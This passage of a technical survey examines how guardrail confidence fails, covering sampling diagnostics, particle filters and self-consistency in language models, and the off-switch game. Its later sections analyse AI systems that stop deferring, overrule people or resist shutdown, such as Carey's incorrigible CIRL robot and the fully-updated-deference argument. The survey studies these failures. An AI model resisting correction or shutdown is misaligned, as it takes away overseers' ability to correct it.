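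In Choi and Glynn's original example, the designer aims the sampling distribution at the more likely side. As the sample grows, the estimate becomes more accurate, then stops improving for a long time because the remaining error comes from the other side. It improves again only once the sample is large enough to include that side. Drawing half of the runs from a distribution aimed at one side and half from a distribution aimed at the other solves the problem, but the designer has to know about both sides.

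### Diagnostics for Markov chains

The Markov chain moves that separate copied particles can also sample from a posterior on their own, a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In the type that Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, analyses, each step draws a new hypothesis from a fixed proposal and accepts it with probability

min(1, w(new) / w(old)).

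If the program rejects it, the chain stays where it is. Brown found that this again takes about e^L steps in high dimensions, under conditions like those of Theorem 1.1.

Operators usually run several chains and compute R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A value close to 1 means the chains agree, and operators commonly take this as evidence of convergence.

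Brown shows that no diagnostic computed from the chains' output, including R-hat, is reliable in general. Suppose two targets have weights that are proportional everywhere except in a region B, and the chains for both targets use the same random numbers. If no proposed hypothesis falls in B, the two sets of chains are identical, so every diagnostic gives the same result for both. If the first target's chains pass a diagnostic, the second target's chains pass it too, even if B holds half of the second target's probability.

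In the million-state example, B is the harmful state. Four chains with 1,000 states each would miss it 99.6% of the time. When they did, their output would be identical to what the same random numbers would produce if the harmful state were impossible.

Brown has a stronger result for R-hat. In a series of problems where the chance of ever proposing something in B shrinks to zero, the probability that R-hat passes while every chain gives a wrong answer approaches one. This result holds only if the monitored quantity varies within the chains. If the operator monitors harm itself and every sampled state is safe, harm does not vary, and Brown's definition sets R-hat to infinity. The check then fails, but it would fail in the same way for an action that really was safe.

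*MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of diagnostics can certify that a chain has converged, even with more chains, longer chains or smarter diagnostics. But it shows how to choose diagnostics that minimize the worst undetected error. With assumptions about the kind of error to expect, it gives a limit on how much error can remain.

### What a clean sample can establish

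A low ESS, a high Pareto k, or disagreement between chains is a good reason for a guardrail to defer, even if some deferrals turn out to be unnecessary. Passing these checks shows only that the sampled hypotheses look consistent with each other. The sample could still be missing an important hypothesis.

If 1,000 independent samples contain no harmful state, the operator can be 95% confident that harmful states have a probability below 0.3% under the proposal. But the guardrail depends on their probability under the target, which can be higher by a factor of up to the largest possible weight.

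If the operator knows that no weight can exceed 10, the probability of harm under the target is below 3%. In the million-state example, the largest weight is 500,000.5, so the operator can conclude nothing about the target from the sample. A limit on the weights has to come from knowledge of the problem, such as how well any hypothesis could fit the data, because the sampled weights don't show how large an unsampled one might be.

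## Loss of diversity in language model sampling

Some language model systems run a particle filter with pieces of text as the particles, so the mathematics of weight collapse and impoverishment applies to them directly. Many more systems ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. These systems don't resample, but their samples can still agree on a wrong answer.

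### Particle filters on partial answers

A model solving a hard mathematics problem may write thousands of tokens, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. A particle filter works on N partial solutions at once and drops the ones that seem to be going badly. It relies on a process reward model, a second network that reads an unfinished solution and estimates the chance that it will end in a right answer. The filter repeats the same three steps as the one that located the robot, with writing in place of movement:

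1. **Extend.** The language model adds a passage to each partial solution.
2. **Weight.** The reward model gives each one a score r, and the software sets weights proportional to exp(r).
3. **Resample.** The software resamples the solutions by weight. Copies start from identical text and differ only in what the model writes next.

At the end, the software usually returns the finished solution with the highest score.

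Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that the reward model is overconfident early in a solution. They cut off solutions to 128 problems at 1,000 tokens and compared the reward model's scores with how often the language model went on to reach a right answer. The scores were consistently too high. Adding the same amount to every r would not change the weights, so the harm comes from differences between the scores. Early passages reveal little about the final answer, so the scores should be almost equal, but they varied a lot.

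Suppose the reward model gives one of eight partial solutions a 98% chance of success and the other seven 70% each. If r is the log-odds of these estimates, the first solution gets 75% of the weight and the others 3.6% each, for an effective sample size (ESS) of 1.75. Low-variance resampling makes six copies of the first and gives each of the others a 29% chance of being kept, so an average of three of the eight solutions remain. If all eight were about equally promising, the filter has discarded an average of five for no good reason.

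The remedy is a form of tempering that depends on the ESS. The software divides every r by a temperature,

temperature = (N / ESS) · (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the last one. It does this only in the first half of the run, and only when the ESS is at most half of N, so the temperature is never below 1. In the example, a tenth of the way through, the temperature is 4.1. The leading solution's weight falls from 75% to 23%, and it gets about two copies instead of six.

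Giannone and colleagues tested this on AIME problems with small Qwen models. The figures are the percentage of problems solved, averaged over filters with 2 to 32 particles:

| Model | AIME 2024, standard filter | AIME 2024, with remedy | AIME 2025, standard filter | AIME 2025, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 25.1 |
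| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.2 | 11.4 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 | 25.0 | 18.6 | 20.8 |

Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons. The largest gain was for Qwen3-1.7B with a limit of 12,000 tokens per solution, where its AIME 2025 score rose from 26.6% to 38.9%. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the score fell from 20.0% to 18.9%. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two points means little. The remedy can't help if the reward model consistently prefers wrong solutions, because it weakens that preference without reversing it.

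#### The model's own uncertainty as the weight

Reward models are expensive to train and don't exist for many subjects. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward model with the language model's own token entropy, which is low when the model is confident in its next token. The filter makes more copies of partial solutions with low recent entropy, so in effect it resamples on the model's confidence.

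According to the paper, a single brief drop in entropy could in theory make the whole set collapse onto a flawed solution. To prevent this, the software standardises the entropies at each step, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, before it computes the weights. Even so, if 15 of 16 solutions have the same entropy and one has a lower value, that one gets about 80% of the weight, or 13 of the 16 copies on average. The size of the drop makes no difference in this case, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Real entropies vary more than this, so such extreme weights are probably rare.

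The method helped on average. On the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, it raised the share of correct solutions by 6.1 percentage points over independent sampling. For 2026 alone, the share rose from 5.6% to 14.7%.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how resampling can inflate agreement on a wrong answer. The problem asks how many ways there are to place coloured chips on a 5 × 5 grid, and the answer is 902. In 32 independent attempts, the most common answer was 2, with 11 votes (34%), so a guardrail that treated agreement as confidence would have deferred. A variant of the filter was then run with eight particles and a hint from a stronger model. Six of the eight final solutions gave 1022, so the same guardrail would have seen 75% agreement on a wrong answer. Five of those six were identical copies, and the eight particles contained only three distinct solutions.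 The hint explains part of the change. Picking the solution with the lowest entropy, instead of voting, would have given the right answer here.

The ESS can't reveal these copies because the standard procedure resets the weights after resampling, as *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) calls the result lineage collapse, meaning many particles with few independent ancestors. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) describes the same mismatch between ESS and ancestry in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. Counting distinct ancestors would reveal the problem and take almost no computation.

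The same problem occurs when the particles are theories written in plain language, as they might be in a guardrail that weighs competing explanations of a danger. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the duplicates after each resampling, which keeps the set from collapsing.

#### When these filters work

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved a limit on the error of such a filter:

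error ≤ √(H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1) / N).

Here H is the number of steps, C_act is the largest factor by which one step can raise the true chance of success, and C_χ² measures how far the reward model's preferences are from the correct ones. The error is the largest difference, over all sets of answers, between the probability the filter gives a set and the correct probability. With 100 steps, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, the formula gives four million particles to keep the error below 0.1. That number is sufficient and may be far more than necessary, but the experiments above used at most 32 particles.

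Even with a perfect reward model, the standard filter can need a number of particles that grows with √H, where H is the solution length. If the scores can be wrong by a constant factor, every filter that does not look ahead needs more particles as solutions get longer.

In tests with short stories, where Golowich and colleagues could compute the correct distribution, both quantities in the formula predicted the filter's error. On ten mathematics problems, however, a less accurate reward model often coincided with more correct answers. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, while also removing some correct ones.

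A filter that is good at finding answers can therefore still be bad at representing uncertainty, which a guardrail needs it to do well. Even a perfect filter would not show how likely the model was to be correct in the first place, because it targets the model's distribution over solutions given that the solution is correct.

### Agreement among independent samples

In ordinary repeated sampling, a model generates each answer independently. If it gives answer a to question x with probability q(a | x), the share of samples that give a approaches q(a | x) as the number of samples grows. More samples give a more precise estimate of q, but they don't show whether a is correct. If the model gives the same wrong date 90% of the time, about 9 of 10 samples will agree on it, and so will about 900 of 1,000.

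Agreement between samples is still useful if a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another while its right ones match. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate course, with 50 answers for each question they ran. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The error rate over all cases was 52%, so a guardrail that required 80% agreement would have reduced it by only four percentage points, at a coverage of 77%.

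GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for every person who ran them. Part of this agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer for only 56% of questions, which suggests shuffling as a simple test for multiple-choice guardrails. A few questions may have a wrong answer key, and the course runs did not record exact model versions, but a smaller run with a recorded version showed the same overconfidence.

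The model is old, but a small test of newer models showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, was wrong on 20% of the questions where its samples agreed this often.

#### Errors with no disagreement at all

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at the extreme case. They call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer, and that answer is wrong. They then tested how well different confidence scores separate such errors from right answers, using four open models and two sets of factual questions. The table gives the range of AUROC:

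| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on two models | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail here because it assigns its highest confidence to errors that the model repeats. The more informative results are that probes still worked fairly well and that having a second model read the answer helped further.

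Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more errors that stayed the same across samples. A guardrail that checks whether samples agree may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

#### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with themselves, switching only their reasoning mode on or off. For each problem with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, the study computes

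C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples match. If six samples are wrong and four of them give the same answer while the other two differ from it and from each other, C is 12/30, or 0.4.

With reasoning on, the average C was higher in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the 32-billion-parameter model on the MATH-500 benchmark, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. This could be because the model gets different problems wrong when it reasons, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong. C was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

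Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled for majority voting, and on MATH-500 a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. A guardrail has fewer errors to catch when the model reasons, but more of the remaining ones look like confident right answers.

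The log-probability of the answer was even less reliable. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high log-probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong answer when it was on. An operator who set a threshold in one mode and then switched to the other would let through the worse answers.

### Narrowing during reinforcement learning

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. This training tends to make a model's outputs more alike. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) measured a drop in the diversity of wording, logic and meaning.

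Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how training reduces diversity. The model tries each training problem a few times, typically eight. Correct solutions that the model already favours appear more often in these attempts, so training rewards them more often and makes them even more likely. Other correct solutions become less likely.

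The effect appears when the model gets many attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the same problems for 20 rounds. Between the 5th and 20th rounds, its average single-attempt success rate on two other benchmarks barely changed, going from 37.3% to 37.7%. Pass@256, the share of problems solved in at least one of 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. On the remaining 29.4% of problems, up from 24.8%, no method of counting votes among the attempts could have found the right answer.

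Chen and colleagues argue that most of this training could not have widened the range of problems the model can solve. A problem with one success in eight attempts already has a Pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so further updates on it only concentrate the model's output. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above that of the original model on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also produced solutions to some problems that the original model had never solved, but the trained model failed on a larger number that the original had solved.

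Narrower output can help a guardrail. When a model stops giving wrong answers, its samples become less diverse and agreement among them becomes more trustworthy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a fall in average entropy can mean fewer errors, less redundant wording or the loss of correct solutions. *BODHI* (2026) tried to separate these possibilities and found that, even among valid and meaningfully different continuations, models trained by reinforcement learning spread their probability less than models trained on another model's solutions, so the removal of mistakes doesn't fully explain the loss of diversity.

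### Different models, same mistakes

Asking a second model may not get around the first model's habits, because models often share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in a collection of 349 models and 60% in another of 71. These rates were about double the paper's baselines or higher. More accurate models had more correlated errors, which is a problem for an operator who wants to check one strong model with another.

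In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, but weak models outvoting strong ones could account for some of it. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

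Tan and colleagues seem to contradict this. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. But this figure counts every question that the first model got wrong, including those the second got right, while the other two studies count only questions that both models got wrong. A guardrail that acts when two models agree depends on a product:

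P(same wrong answer | first wrong) = P(second wrong | first wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong).

If the second model also fails on half of the first model's errors, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, 30% of the first model's errors pass the check. This share also depends on the answer format. Two models that both miss a four-option question have only three wrong options to choose from, whereas Tan and colleagues used free answers, which allow more distinct wrong answers. A second model is a useful check, but it will still miss some errors, and the operator has to measure how many for each task.

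### How far the particle filter analogy goes

All these cases involve a set of possibilities that shrinks while confidence stays high or rises. They differ in how closely they match a particle filter:

| Case | Particles | Weights | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on partial answers | Partial answers | Reward scores or entropy | Yes |
| Repeated sampling | Finished answers | All equal | None |
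| Voting across models | One answer per model | Usually equal | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts, kept only briefly | Rewards play a similar part | None, because training adjusts probabilities |
| A single stated confidence | None | None | None |

The theorems about collapsing weights apply only to the first row. Even there, they assume the weights come from a likelihood, and a reward score is at best a rough substitute for one.

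In repeated sampling, every draw is independent, so the samples can't lose diversity by descending from the same few partial solutions. An answer missing from the first ten samples can appear in the eleventh, whereas a filter can't recover a discarded partial solution unless the model writes it again. Adding particles delays a filter's collapse, but adding samples doesn't correct a model that assigns a much higher probability to a wrong answer than to the right one.

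When a model states 95% confidence, there is no sample that anyone could inspect, so there is no effective sample size (ESS) to compute. The model may have compared several possibilities or none. Explaining an overconfident number as "weight collapse" would therefore be a metaphor.

The mathematics of resampling exactly describes some kinds of training. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) studies simple models that count which words follow which, and repeatedly refits them to text they generated. A variant that makes up k of M occurrences eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M, by chance alone, like one room's particles in the two-room example.

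*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) derives the loss of diversity under repeated finite resampling, but states that the result does not cover neural optimisation in general. Reinforcement learning on a neural network does not replace the network's knowledge with a finite set of copies. The network normally keeps some probability on answers it rarely gives, so later training can bring them back. Much of the narrowing also comes from the reward rather than from chance.

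The analogy is testable. If narrowing during training resembles impoverishment, agreement should rise while accuracy stays the same, and a guardrail with a fixed agreement threshold should let more errors through. Ding's results fit this. In the run with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 had higher self-agreement than a smaller model in the same family (89% against 82%), and both had an accuracy of 48%. But those are two different models. Althoubi kept the model the same, but reasoning changed both its accuracy and its agreement. Chen and colleagues measured the narrowing but not its effect on a confidence score.

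A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would take checkpoints of one model from reinforcement learning that have equal accuracy per attempt and compare the selective risk of an agreement threshold at equal coverage. If selective risk rose over training, the analogy would be useful for predicting how guardrails behave. If it stayed level or fell, the narrowing would have removed mostly scattered errors, and agreement would be no worse a confidence score than before.

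## Deferring to people because the AI is unsure what they want

In the guardrails described so far, a designer decides when the system should defer. Another proposal gives the AI its own reason to defer. An AI that aims to do what a person wants, but is unsure what that is, can expect better results if it lets the person stop it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the principles behind this idea: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The AI's reason to defer comes from its uncertainty, so overconfidence weakens that reason.

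### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one decision by a robot and one by a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
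- announce the action and wait, after which the person either allows it (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0).

A person who chooses well allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0), and the robot's expected value for it is E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person, the robot has to decide from the average alone, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is

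Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting therefore gains 2, even though the robot was already 90% sure the action was good.

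In this version, asking carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results need this assumption, and Garber, Subramani and colleagues repeat the point in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). If asking carries a penalty c, the robot in the example defers only when 20(1 − p) > c, where p is the probability it assigns to the action being good. It therefore acts when p > 1 − c/20, which is Chow's rule again, with 20 as the penalty for an error.

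### What overconfidence does to the gain

Now let the robot wrongly believe that the action is good with probability 0.999:

| | Correct belief (0.9) | Overconfident belief (0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of acting | 7 | 9.97 |
| Expected value of waiting | 9 | 9.99 |
| Perceived gain from deferring | 2 | 0.02 |
| Human error rate at which the robot stops deferring, if asking is free | 18% | 0.2% |

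The robot now stops deferring if the penalty for asking is above 0.02, even though the true gain from asking, before the penalty, is still 2. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot acts without asking and does 1.5 worse on average than if it had asked.

In the last row, the person can make mistakes. If they give the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting is worth 10p(1 − ε) − 20(1 − p)ε. A robot with the correct belief should defer to someone who is wrong one time in ten, but the overconfident robot would overrule someone who is wrong one time in a hundred, even with no penalty for asking.

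*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar example. An assistant thinks a hotel booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so the assistant stops deferring if the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves, so that error rate is plausible. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident assistant will not defer.

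Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. With a 2% error rate, the assistant loses nothing by hearing the user's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever the answer was. Whether that is reasonable depends on its prior. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values correctly, but they now need a correct prior over those values.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

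Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any case in which the person overrules the robot's best guess. As σ approaches zero, the first term vanishes, but the second remains as long as the person might overrule the robot. A robot that is certain will therefore not wait for a fallible person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with a partly rational person, a robot needs uncertainty to keep its off switch.

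A robot should sometimes overrule a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain about what people want would also overrule a competent adult who tries to correct it.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot uncertain about everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists calibrated uncertainty as a condition for the off-switch result.

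### When each side knows something different

Deference can also fail when the AI is calibrated and the person is perfectly rational. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely:

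| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The worst result of running code for version 1.0 is −1, so the assistant can run it without asking and ask only about the other code, which raises the average to 1.75.

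The example assumes that the assistant can't tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the person can make every decision with no loss of value. But giving the person more information, or letting the two communicate a limited amount, sometimes makes the AI defer less.

### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

An AI that is unsure what a person wants can still have no reason to obey them, if obeying isn't the better choice under any of the possibilities it considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs examples of this in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where an AI tries to maximise a person's reward and infers it from the person's behaviour.

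In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the AI uses 2 + 52θ instead. The AI then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it believes about θ.

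In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which the other cases can't offset because they are worth at most 2 each. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the AI treats the command as evidence about θ, and its formula makes continuing look better for either value of θ. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem.

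Hard-coding the AI to obey a shutdown command makes the game worth 0.9 to the person. But the faulty version of the AI will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. Carey therefore argues for a small, verified shutdown module that the AI has no incentive to remove or avoid, and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

#### Missing a reason behind an order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that complete obedience is not the right goal either. They prove that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model can do better by inferring what the person wants than by always obeying. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

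This result depends on the robot having the correct model of the person's preferences. The robot in the simulations assumed that these preferences were a weighted sum of features of each action, and it estimated the weights from the person's orders. When its model lacked some of the features that mattered, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When its model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it did with the correct model and still did better than one that always obeyed.

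For example, suppose a cleaning robot's model of what people want includes speed and cleanliness but not noise. If someone orders it to use a slow, quiet setting that cleans no better, the order will look like a mistake to the robot, however it weighs speed against cleanliness. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen to obey if it had inferred the person's preferences by maximum likelihood (picking the weights that make the orders most probable). With a correct model, a robot using this method would almost always obey a person's first order. A low rate of agreement suggests that the model is missing features, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were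 missing and did no harm otherwise.

Carey describes a robot that would pass such a test and still be dangerous. It can't tell a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly during the test and then performs the bad action every time afterwards. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

### Does deference end once the AI has learned enough?

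In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns this into a general objection:

1. The AI defers because people's behaviour carries information about what it should aim for.
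2. It could get the same information by watching people or questioning them, without letting them switch it off.
3. Once it has learned all it can, a person's attempt to stop it tells it nothing new, so it has no reason to comply.
4. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

If the AI learns the right values, this may be harmless. The objection is that an AI with the wrong rule for interpreting people could still have the wrong values after seeing all the evidence. People would then want to switch it off and correct the rule, and it would resist.

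If designers tried to keep the AI permanently uncertain by making it believe that human behaviour reveals little about its goal, the AI would also learn little from someone pressing its off switch, so it would lose its reason to defer. If no evidence could ever settle the uncertainty, the AI would act on the average of its possible goals, as though it had one fixed goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) prints replies by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and answers from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell argues that "keep observing" is also an action. If observing is certain to be harmless, there is no problem, and if it might not be, the AI has a reason to announce it and wait as usual. He also says that an AI should never become certain of something completely wrong, because that could happen only if its prior had ruled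 out the truth. He adds that if the prior excludes a person's true values but includes others that would deliver 99.9% of the benefit, the person would still probably be far better off than without the AI.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop asking people what they want, even while it is uncertain, once it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering. It will then act on its average estimate, which he expects to be far from what people value. An AI with a slightly wrong learning rule would still resist correction, though nobody would need to switch off an AI with a perfect one.

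Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether the AI can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's reply about observation works only if the AI allows that its observing might be harmful. His 99.9% reply requires the AI to settle on values nearly as good as the true ones. Bayesian learning does not ensure this, because it favours the hypothesis that best fits the data. Two hypotheses about what someone wants could predict the same everyday behaviour but differ completely about one drastic action.

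### Becoming certain of the nearest wrong hypothesis

A system's model is misspecified when the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. Suppose a household robot could take over a weekly chore. The result would please its owner in 60% of weeks (+10) and annoy them in the other 40% (−20), for an average of −2. The robot considers only two hypotheses and gives them equal prior probability. Under the first, the result pleases the owner 70% of the time, for an average of +1. Under the second, it pleases them 30% of the time, for an average of −11.

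It has records of past weeks. Each good week multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each bad week divides them by 7/3. The owner knows the true rate and would refuse if asked. The table assumes that exactly 60% of the recorded weeks were good:

| Weeks recorded | Probability of the 70% hypothesis | Robot's choice if it does not ask | Perceived gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
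| 0 | 50% | Do nothing | 0.5 |
| 10 | 84% | Do nothing | 0.84 |
| 20 | 97% | Take over the chore | 0.36 |
| 50 | 99.98% | Take over the chore | 0.002 |
| 100 | 99.999996% | Take over the chore | 0.0000005 |

From 20 weeks on, asking would actually gain 2 per week. But the more evidence the robot has, the less it expects to gain from asking, and after 100 weeks almost any downside to asking would stop it. Its calculations are all correct, and the data do favour 70% over 30%.

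*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) states the general rule for a finite list of hypotheses and credits it to Berk. The posterior settles on the hypothesis whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the data (the L of importance sampling, with the truth as p and the hypothesis as q). In the example, the divergence is 0.023 for the 70% hypothesis and 0.192 for the 30% hypothesis. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for much larger models, under certain conditions. The divergence does not measure the harm of acting on the selected hypothesis.

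*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior may never settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the true rate is 50% and the hypotheses are still 30% and 70%. Neither is closer to the truth, but after 10,000 weeks the numbers of good and bad weeks typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of more than 10³⁶ to one. The robot will be over 99% sure of one hypothesis about 96% of the time, and chance alone decides which.

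More data can even make the posterior worse. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted standard regression models, which assume constant noise, to data in which the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with more and more variables.

#### Updating more slowly

Bervoets and colleagues study a partial remedy. After each observation, the system moves only a fraction γ of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one, and γ shrinks over time, for example as 1/n after n observations. They prove that the system's predictions then approach those of the best mixture of its hypotheses, rather than those of the best single hypothesis.

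In the example, a belief of 75% in the first hypothesis and 25% in the second predicts that exactly 60% of weeks will be good. The expected value of the chore is then 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 11 = −2, which is correct, so the robot would not take over the chore without asking. This works because 60% lies between the 30% and 70% that the two hypotheses predict. If the true rate were 20%, no mixture of the two could match it.

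#### Why more computation does not help

The robot with the weekly chore has an exact posterior, so a million particles would give the same answer as the arithmetic above. A larger sample might have helped if a particle filter had dropped a hypothesis by chance, but that did not happen here.

Adding the missing hypothesis would help. If the robot had also considered 60%, with the same prior as the others, that hypothesis would be about ten times as probable as 70% after 100 weeks, and about 80,000 times as probable after 500. But someone has to think of it first, as with the harm-predicting guardrails of Bengio and colleagues.

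An operator can check for each problem separately. If the answer changes when the program reruns the same data with many more particles, the original sample was too small. To check for misspecification, the operator has to compare the favoured hypothesis with the data, not just with its rivals. The 70% hypothesis predicts 700 good weeks out of 1,000, give or take 15, but the records show 600.

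## Changed inputs, updated models and adversaries

An operator chooses a confidence threshold using particular inputs and a particular model, usually while nobody is trying to get past the guardrail. If any of these conditions changes, a threshold that was right at first may let more errors through, while the guardrail's log looks the same as before.

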